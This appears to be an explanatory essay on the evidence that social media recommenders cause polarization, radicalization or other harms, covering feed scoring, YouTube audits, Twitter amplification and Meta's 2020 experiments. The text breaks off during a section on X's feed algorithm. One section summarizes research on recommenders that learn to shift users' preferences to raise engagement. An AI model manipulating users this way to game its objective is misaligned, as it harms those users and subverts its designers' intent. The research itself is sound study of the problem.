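# Attributing societal harm to AI: lessons from the disputed evidence on recommender systems

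## Recommender systems and what it means to attribute a harm to one

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s to sell more goods, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s. Their recommenders, called feed algorithms, order the posts in a user's feed. Researchers usually compare them with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Nearly five billion people now use social media. Over the past fifteen years, critics have blamed social media recommenders for political polarization, for radicalizing viewers and for a decline in teenagers' mental health.

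A very large research literature has not settled whether they are right. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes observational studies that find worrying associations and experiments that find little or nothing. Some of this is real disagreement about facts, but much of it comes from researchers using the same name for different questions. The differences between those questions are easier to see with a basic understanding of how recommender systems work.

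### How a feed gets made

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the common design of recommender systems in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so the system first narrows the posts to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that look roughly suitable. A machine-learned model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or report each candidate, based mainly on how similar users engaged with similar posts in the past. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos, and knowing the user's age or sex adds little to that.

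Next comes scoring. The system multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w* that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X, formerly Twitter, published its working weights in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walkthrough of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The example below uses X's weights with invented probabilities.

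| Post | Like (× 0.5) | Reply (× 5) | Report (× −234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.127 |
| A provocative political post | 5% | 6% | 0.05% | 0.208 |

The political post ranks higher, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 1 reverses the order, with the photo scoring 0.087 and the political post −0.032. The weights can put the political post first even if nobody at the company has any view about political posts.

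The system then sorts posts mostly by score, with some corrections. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 (the political post would still rank first, at 0.156) and lowers the scores of the second and third posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the screen. Finally, the system adds the user's response to the behavioral record it learns from, so its next predictions are based partly on behavior that the previous ones helped produce.

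Platforms keep changing the weights, so a study of "the algorithm" is a study of one version of it. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. The company realized in 2019 that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 54 times the weight of a like. In August 2026 a reply had ten times the weight. Mick, a user who follows the public code, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X then increased the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December.

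Reading the code does not reveal its effects either. X says it released the code so that outsiders could audit it, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (2026). Narayanan had already pointed out the limits of such audits after an earlier release, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). The code in that earlier release multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Only an experiment could measure the effect on the posts' reach, which might have grown by less or more than that because it depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them.

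### Where the charges came from

The activist Eli Pariser made the first charge in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, arguing that personalization would show people more of what they already agreed with and cut them off from everything else. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the charge of radicalization in a March 2018 *New York Times* column. She wrote that YouTube recommended white supremacist material to her after she watched videos of Trump rallies, and she argued that the site pushed viewers toward ever more extreme content whatever they started with. The psychologist Jean Twenge did most to popularize the charge about teenagers, in a 2017 *Atlantic* article that tied rising adolescent depression to smartphones and social media. That charge gained force in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents that included the company's research on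 how teenage girls felt about Instagram.

Tufekci's accusation is about what a recommender shows people, while Twenge's is about phones and platforms as a whole and could be true even if every feed were chronological.

Recommenders also interested AI safety writers because they looked like an example of misalignment already in operation, with a simple objective, an enormous user base and a harm that nobody had intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will end up misaligned with what people want, because nobody can write down every goal and exception in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes his argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that a system built to maximize clicks gets the most clicks by making its users more predictable.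 He wrote that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to push people toward such views, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

The claim that recommender systems learn to change users' tastes is much stronger than the claim that feeds reward outrage. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubted that current ones did. It argued that changing a person's tastes is hard, and that any gain from it would be hidden by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. Narayanan's figures give this argument some support. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, which is a poor signal for learning slow manipulation, although he also thinks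 recommenders are far more accurate about crowds than about individuals.

### What the models of preference change can tell us

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) made the worry testable in computer experiments. A system scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users or driving some away to make prediction easier. The paper calls an incentive to influence users this way "present" if the behavior would raise performance, "revealed" if the learning method would pick it up given enough training, and "pursued" if the system does it. Russell's historical claim requires both that recommender systems pursued the incentive and that this had a large effect on politics.

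In one of the first experiments, which were deliberately tiny, a program had to forecast two random numbers. The best forecast for each was zero, but a wrong forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to make the wrong forecast. When Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and kept copying the best performers, the programs often did. The researchers then built a toy news site in which seeing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on whether they liked the top story. The outer loop produced more accurate recommenders, but also faster and larger drift in users' interests. The researchers stress that drift happened in this environment "by construction", so the finding is that a change in training method can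 make drift worse even when the stated objective stays the same.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated more elaborate users, who shifted their tastes toward whatever they expected the feed to offer. One recommender planned ahead to maximize long-run engagement, while a short-sighted one considered only the next choice. The planner scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same content by the users' original tastes, the planner's score fell to −0.08 and the short-sighted system's to 1.99. The planner had moved users toward tastes that made their choices less random. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less, so a recommender can shift preferences without planning ahead. A version of the planner penalized for moving people away from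 their starting tastes, or from where they would have drifted under random recommendations, gave up some engagement (5.28) and scored 6.21 by the original tastes.

The simulations show what could happen if real users behaved like the simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the planner would act on its incentive, that real users may respond differently, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The simulations help identify which designs to measure, with long-horizon systems near the top of the list, but they don't estimate how much any real platform has changed anyone.

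### What an attribution claims

Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a baseline for measuring how far a recommender had moved its users. Every attribution needs a baseline of some kind. An attribution is a claim that a harm, or a stated part of it, would not have happened without a particular system or feature. It therefore depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or society without it. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers look for a stand-in. They may assign people to conditions at random or use a natural experiment, an event outside their control (such as a staggered launch or an outage) that they can treat as if it were randomly assigned.

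Researchers should first define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. They need to specify which change, for whom, over what period, and compared with what. Leaving out one of these can reverse the answer. For example, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

Studies in this literature usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), so that effects on different measures can be compared. An effect of 0.1 SD is a tenth of the typical spread between people. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that alternative feed rankings reduced it by about 0.03 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale.

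Each estimate carries a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level. Suppose a study estimates 0.02 SD with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07. This is a null result, meaning that the researchers detected no effect, but it does not show that the effect is zero, since 0.07 is also compatible with the data. Many experiments report an intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between the assigned groups whether or not people complied. If half of those told to quit an app keep using it, and the instruction affects only the people who obey, the intention-to-treat effect will be half the effect of quitting.

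### Four questions in one sentence

"The algorithm causes polarization" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

A claim that a recommender system caused a harm may be about one ranking rule, for example that people would be less hostile to their opponents if Facebook had weighted a reshare at 1.5 from the start. This compares the actual feed with a slightly different one on the same platform. Stray and colleagues asked a question of this kind for volunteers using desktop computers, and they expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such rankings for everyone.

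A claim of harm may instead be about having a feed algorithm at all, in which case the usual comparison is a chronological feed. That baseline is less neutral than it sounds. Narayanan points out that newest-first is also an algorithm and also favors accounts that already have an audience. Nor does it solve the problem of volume. In 2016, before Instagram ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. If a study found that the two feeds had the same effect, both could still be harmful.

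The claim may instead concern one person's access to a platform. When a teenager deletes Instagram, she loses the recommender, but she also loses messages from friends, the habit of posting and about an hour of daily screen time. Any change in her mood reflects the combined effect of all these changes. Her friends also stay on the app, so quitting alone could leave her lonelier even if the whole class would be happier without it.

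Most of the public argument is about a larger effect, that of a platform's existence on a society. The counterfactual is a country where nobody has the platform and where newspapers, politicians and advertisers never adapted to it. Narayanan, for example, quotes a former social media producer describing how Fox News deliberately posted divisive content because it drew comments. Anyone who leaves the platform still lives among people who use it and under politicians it helped to succeed.

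Adding up a platform's effects on individuals does not give its effect on society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed American users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends, so a researcher who counted only the direct effect would have missed most of the total. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Social effects can also dampen individual ones. If an effect does not reverse when its cause is removed, which is called hysteresis, researchers cannot learn what the platform's arrival did by removing it now.

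### The order of work

Anyone who wants to attribute a harm to a recommender has to do several things, roughly in this order:

1. Find out what the system actually shows people, and how much of it they would have looked for anyway.
2. Choose one of the four questions and write down the estimand, including the period and the comparison.
3. Find variation that fits it. Random changes to a feed suit questions about ranking, and paying people to leave a platform suits questions about personal access. For whole populations researchers mostly depend on launches, outages and bans.
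4. Work out which effect sizes the result excludes, and for which of the four questions.
5. Set the result beside studies that used other methods and so probably went wrong in other ways.
6. Decide what the evidence can support outside the study: a finding about one person's death, say, or a warning about a newer kind of system that nobody has yet tested this way.

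## Auditing what a system recommends: the dispute over YouTube and radicalization

Outsiders could check at least part of Zeynep Tufekci's 2018 charge against YouTube, because anyone can open a video and write down what the site recommends next. Researchers call a systematic version of this an audit. An audit measures exposure, meaning what a system shows people, but not how that exposure affects them. Tufekci's charge requires both that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos and that watching them changes people.

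Exposure is hard to interpret because a person who watches white nationalist videos on YouTube may have gone there looking for them. Researchers have tried four designs, each better than the last at separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's existing interests.

### Crawling the links

The simplest kind of audit involves no real viewers. A program collects the recommendations attached to a large set of videos or channels, then simulates a user clicking through them at random. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, applied this method to more than two million recommendations from May to July 2019. They compared mainstream media channels with three political communities: the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ; the "Alt-lite", which entertained white nationalist ideas while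 disowning them; and the Alt-right, whose content the study treated as extreme. A simulated user who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. With video recommendations, the rate was about one in 2,000.

The paper's main evidence of radicalization came from 72 million comments under the videos. The researchers followed people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos. Of those they could still track a year later, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had started by commenting only on mainstream media. Most of these comments were probably sympathetic, since only five of the 900 the researchers read criticized the video. So some people did move toward the Alt-right, but the comments don't show how they found the videos. Ribeiro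 and colleagues said their crawl, which left out personalization, could not support "bold claims" about the algorithm.

Ledwich and Zaitsev published a similar crawl at about the same time and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that YouTube favored mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026). Yet 16% of the paths in their data led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with about 5% in Ribeiro's, according to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022). A crawl can show that a path exists but not how many people take it, because it doesn't involve real users.

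### Scripted accounts

Personalization is central to Tufekci's story, so later auditors gave their programs a past. They set up automated accounts, often called sock puppets, had each one watch a scripted series of videos, and recorded what YouTube then offered. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 of them. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political leanings, for 30 seconds apiece, and then followed a trail of "up next" recommendations. The researchers scored videos by who had shared them on Twitter:

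slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

Here R and L count the prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts that the sharers followed, so the score runs from −1 to +1.

The homepage was clearly personalized. Its first video matched the account's own leaning 58% of the time for very left accounts and 65.5% for very right ones. The average slant of the like-minded videos recommended to very right accounts barely rose along the trail of recommendations, from +0.77 to +0.79. But the share of recommendations pointing to channels on existing lists of radical, conspiratorial or otherwise "problematic" channels roughly doubled, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

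Those last two figures are nearly the same fact, although one sounds reassuring and the other alarming. If each video has a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, a trail of twenty videos will include at least one such video about a third of the time.

Unlike people, scripted accounts also click on everything they are told to. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what would happen if users followed the recommendations. The same limitation applies to newer audits of short-video feeds, whose findings conflict. In a 2025 paper, *Normalizing toxicity*, misogynistic content grew from 13% to 56% of what four scripted user types received on "For You" feeds over five days. It kept rising for the types built around loneliness and radicalism, while softer material began to replace it for the other two. On YouTube Shorts, a team led by Mert Can Cakmak found that recommendations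 drifted away from politics and toward entertainment, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025). The audits used different feeds and different scripts, and a script is only a researcher's guess at how somebody behaves.

### Panels of real viewers

A panel records what people watch, so researchers don't have to guess. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which includes the period Tufekci was writing about. People whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of the panel, and their number declined slightly after a peak in late 2016. Viewing did not become more extreme within a sitting. Far-right viewers also visited far-right sites elsewhere on the web, and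 the researchers concluded that viewing mostly reflected preferences people already had.

However, the far right's share of total watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30% over the same period. Its small audience could have watched more each year because of its own tastes or because YouTube's recommender gradually influenced it. The panel data can't distinguish between these explanations because they show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

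Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, filled that gap with a browser extension that also saved the recommendations on the page. It ran on the computers of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. The researchers then wrote down what would count as falling down a "rabbit hole", adding one condition at a time:

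| Condition added | Participants who met it |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an "alternative" or "extremist" channel | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 5.4% |
| The person did not already subscribe to it | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 3.0% |

Visits that met every condition made up 0.01% of all video visits. The people who watched these channels were mainly those who already subscribed to them or to similar ones, and many had scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. The paper also stresses links from outside YouTube, which brought in 47% of the views of extremist channels, but the figure for mainstream news channels was 42%, which makes this evidence weaker.

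Counting subscriptions as proof of demand favors YouTube, because someone who subscribed to a white nationalist channel in 2017 on YouTube's recommendation would appear in the 2020 data as having sought it out. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, and they call their rabbit-hole count a lower bound.

Munger and Phillips proposed an explanation in which the recommender matters less. As Haroon and colleagues summarize it, YouTube lets publishers of extreme material (supply) reach people who already want it (demand), and the chance to earn money encourages publishers to produce more. YouTube could then bear a good deal of responsibility even if its recommendations were neutral.

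### Replaying a person's history

A panel shows what people watched, while scripted accounts show where the recommendations lead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, put the two together. They took the viewing histories of 125 panel members and ran four logged-in bots for each. All four watched the first 60 videos in the person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others stopped imitating and followed a rule, which was to click the top "up next" video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers then calculated:

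preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

The number was positive for all three rules, meaning that YouTube led people to less partisan material than they chose for themselves. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, whom the recommender pulled toward the middle. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

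This is the strongest evidence against the rabbit hole, at least for desktop users in 2023. But the recommender had already influenced the replayed histories, because people picked some of those videos from YouTube's own menus. Chen and colleagues found that 54% of the recommendations shown next to extremist videos led to alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74% of the recommendations that people followed. A bot clicking at random on such a menu will drift toward the middle, while a person who keeps choosing the most extreme video YouTube offers won't. The bot results therefore establish that YouTube's recommendations are milder than heavy viewers' choices, but not what those viewers would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

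### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers looked at.

| Audit | Period | Whose viewing | What counted as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues (crawl) | Mid-2019 | Nobody's | Alt-right channels |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues (panel) | 2016–2019 | Real users | Far-right channels, including the Alt-right |
| Chen and colleagues | Late 2020 | Real users | 322 "alternative" and 290 "extremist" channels |
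| Haroon and colleagues | 2022 or earlier | Scripted accounts | 4,150 channels, including socialist and religious conservative ones |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues (bots) | Early 2023 | Copies of real users | Channels at least two standard deviations to the right of average |

Measured exposure depends heavily on how studies define problematic content. Joe Rogan's podcast alone accounts for 22% of the time that Chen's participants spent on alternative channels, and a reader who considers Rogan harmless would exclude that time. The wider literature uses even looser definitions. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers 23 studies on subjects as varied as white supremacists, anti-vaccine claims and videos unsafe for children.

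YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that the changes halved the watch time that recommendations brought to "borderline content and harmful misinformation". When Chen and colleagues wrote, nobody outside the company had checked that figure against behavioral data. Because of the changes, audits from 2020 onward can't show that the system Tufekci described was harmless, and nobody can now rebuild that system to test it. But the changes don't fully explain the later audits' findings, since the 2016–2019 panel also found no escalation within sittings under the old system.

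### Amplification on Twitter

The YouTube audits lack a random group of real people who never had the recommender. Twitter had such a group because it left a random 1% of users on the chronological feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. This is called a holdback group, a set of users kept off a new feature to measure its long-run effects. AI developers could set one up for a new release.

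In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, used it to study posts by legislators in seven countries. They defined amplification as the extra chance that a user with the ranked feed would see a set of posts, so 100% means the user was twice as likely to see them. The ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six countries, and the difference was not significant in the seventh, Germany. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones, the opposite of what the radicalization story predicts.

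A politician's party did not predict how much the ranked feed amplified that politician. This result and the one for whole parties can both be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose the ranked feed shows each of two politicians from the same party to ten more people. Their party gains twenty readers if those are all different people, but only ten if both politicians reach the same people.

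Random assignment makes this a far better comparison than any YouTube audit, but there was still interference between the groups, because users on the chronological feed saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues think this made the groups more alike and that their figures therefore probably understate the effect.

An average over all users can also hide what happens to some of them. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified posts from far-left friends by 22% for far-left participants. There were only 51 such participants, however, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5% to 43%.

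Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked whether users wanted what the ranked feed gave them. For each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, they collected the top ten posts from the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts in mixed order. Ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Users liked the ranked posts very slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but among political posts, they liked the ranked ones less (−0.18 SD).

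The researchers also re-sorted each person's posts by what that person said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may dislike hostility mainly when it targets their own side. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so they couldn't test what a platform could do with all its posts.

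The chronological comparison is also flawed because people follow accounts the algorithm once showed them, so the baseline already includes some of the algorithm's past influence. Researchers have since used X to study what users value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, labeled the values expressed in the feeds of 715 Americans and, as the title indicates, traced the misalignment to engagement itself.

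### From exposure to effect

Milli's participants also reported feeling 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading ranked posts. They answered about each post immediately after reading it, so nobody knows whether the feeling lasted beyond the survey. To learn whether recommendations change people, researchers have to vary the recommendations and then measure the effects on those who receive them.

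*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a working imitation of YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while others got two from each side.

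The slanted recommendations made liberals' video choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative. Opinions mostly did not change, though the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that did not.

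A menu with three videos on one side and one on the other is not much more slanted than a balanced one, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons. The result is good evidence that somewhat slanted recommendations don't quickly change ordinary people's minds on familiar issues, but much weaker evidence about how a year of watching affects a susceptible person.

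### When the harm is in a small group

A common reply to the reassuring studies is that a recommender could seriously harm a few such susceptible people while every average looked benign. The reply is arithmetically sound. In Chen's data, 0.6% of the 1,181 participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and no average over the whole sample would reveal what happened to them. The numbers were not small nationally, since the 2016–2019 panel implies that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in a typical month.

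However, finding that extreme viewing is concentrated doesn't show that the recommender caused it. For people who are already heavy viewers, the evidence since 2019 suggests that the recommender has a moderating effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled these viewers for their bots and found that the effect was strongest for them, although the heaviest group contained only 17 histories. The stronger case concerning heavy viewers is against YouTube as a host, because it stores the videos, delivers them to subscribers and shares advertising revenue with the people who make them. Changing the ranking formula would not address that criticism.

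The risk to newcomers is harder to dismiss. About 1% of Chen's participants met every rabbit-hole condition and ended up at an extremist channel. If the same held for YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, that would be 2.5 million people in under half a year, though most of them would probably have seen very little extremist content. Nobody has measured what fraction of such viewers go on to join a violent movement. A hypothetical rate of one in 10,000 would mean 250 people, a serious harm that none of these studies could have detected. Measuring the real rate would require following a very large number of new viewers for years, recording what YouTube showed them, and comparing them with a similar group that was shown something else.

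## Randomly changing the feed: the experiments on political polarization

Polarization is easier to study with experiments than violent extremism is. Nearly everyone has feelings about the main political parties, so researchers don't need to find one susceptible viewer in thousands. They can recruit ordinary users, change the feeds of a random group and later ask everyone the same questions. Since 2020 they have done this with tens of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit.

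Some researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which could change its feeds directly. These experiments greatly changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Researchers who worked without a platform's permission have found small effects. The difference may be partly due to Meta influencing the results, but the independent researchers also changed different things about the feed and often measured different attitudes.

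### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta let a team of outside academics help design experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Meta's staff made the changes to the platforms. Four of the experiments changed the feed, and in another, participants were paid to leave the platforms for a while.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. They gave a random group on each platform a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their affective polarization, political knowledge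 and positions on issues did not detectably change.

In a second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about the news, but were no more or less polarized. Because Facebook sharply cut the weight of reshares in 2020, the experiment provides little evidence about their effects when the formula gave them the most weight.

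Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested Eli Pariser's warning about filter bubbles. Most of what people saw on Facebook came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. In a study of about 23,000 people, the researchers randomly chose a group and cut this material in their feeds by about a third for three months. That group saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

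The fourth experiment, which Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025, removed political ads for the six weeks before the election. It covered about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on polarization, opinions of the candidates or turnout. This is partly because most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, often to ask for money, so they were unlikely to change many people's views.

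These experiments are strong evidence against the simple claim that the feed makes people more hostile week by week and that a calmer feed would soon make them less hostile. They are weaker evidence about how people formed their attitudes. Each experiment changed the feeds of people who already used the platforms, at the height of a campaign that also reached them through television, friends and the rest of the internet. Everyone else's feed stayed the same, so the experiments could have missed any effect that occurs only when a whole community's feeds change at once.

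### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The participants were also using an unusual version of Facebook. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, often called "break glass" measures. Some of them changed the ranking algorithm, and therefore the feed of the control group in the chronological experiment.

Bagchi and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 in a letter to *Science*, the journal that had published the experiment. They calculated that untrustworthy news sources' share of views fell by roughly a quarter while the measures were in force. Guess and colleagues had reported that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one. A reader could conclude from this that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, but the comparison may have reflected a few unusual months.

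Suppose, for example, that 4% of posts in both feeds normally come from untrustworthy sources, and that the emergency measures reduce this to 3% in the algorithmic feed but do not change the chronological feed. The experiment would then find a third more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, even though there would be no difference in a normal month.

Guess and colleagues stood by their experiment. They had cautioned in the original paper that the results might not hold at other times or under other versions of the algorithm. Random assignment supports their position up to a point. Both groups experienced the same election and company policies, so the experiment fairly compares the two feeds as Facebook ran them that autumn. But most readers wanted to know the effect of replacing Facebook's ordinary algorithm. If that algorithm carried more misinformation than the emergency version,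 replacing it might have done more good. The emergency measures therefore also weaken the null result on attitudes, by an amount that nobody can now calculate.

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compare Meta's temporary measures to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures their pollution. They also object that the researchers did not disclose the measures at publication, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account. The comparison is unfair if it implies that Meta acted because of the study. The company was responding to the election, and the *New York Times* reported one of the changes in November 2020. But a temporary change distorts a measurement whatever the reason for it, and the papers should have told readers about the measures.

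### How a company can influence research without falsifying it

Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the emergency measures as one example in a broader argument that a company can steer a research field without anyone committing fraud, mainly by deciding who gets access and which studies go ahead. For the 2020 project, two academics with existing ties to Meta chose the rest of the team from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing program. Meta had to approve every design. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called this "independence by permission".

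Wagner also judged the studies to be rigorous. The academics took no payment from Meta and had final say over the papers' content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues present no evidence that Meta altered the 2020 results, and their argument doesn't require any. They worry that a company can favor honest researchers whose methods tend to detect little harm. Short experiments that take a feature away from longtime users would be one such method, since any harm that built up over years is unlikely to disappear in weeks.

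Outsiders also have no way to check the data a company provides. The earlier data-sharing program took almost two years to deliver its data, and several papers had already used it when researchers discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Nobody has shown that this was deliberate, but an accidental error that large could also ruin a study.

The critics' complaint about statistics is more debatable. A P value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely one is to fall below 0.05 by chance, so careful researchers make the test stricter. In the 2020 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, votes for Trump fell by 2.6%, with a P value of 0.015. Correcting for the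 number of outcomes raised the P value to 0.076, which no longer counted as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast this with a Meta study of benefits to well-being, which counted anything below 0.1 as significant.

The stricter test was right for a study with many outcomes, and the researchers had committed to it in advance. But readers who compare the two literatures will see benefits that passed a looser test than the one the harms failed.

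Nobody outside Meta can say what the 2020 studies would have found if the company had no say in their design. The best available check is to compare their findings with those of research that didn't need a platform's permission.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without X's help. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

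About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off, as the Meta study had done, and also the effect of switching it on.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved political opinions to the right. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic one said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. Unfavorable views of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky rose from 33% to 41%. On an index of all the policy and current events questions, the shift was 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to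 test this reliably.

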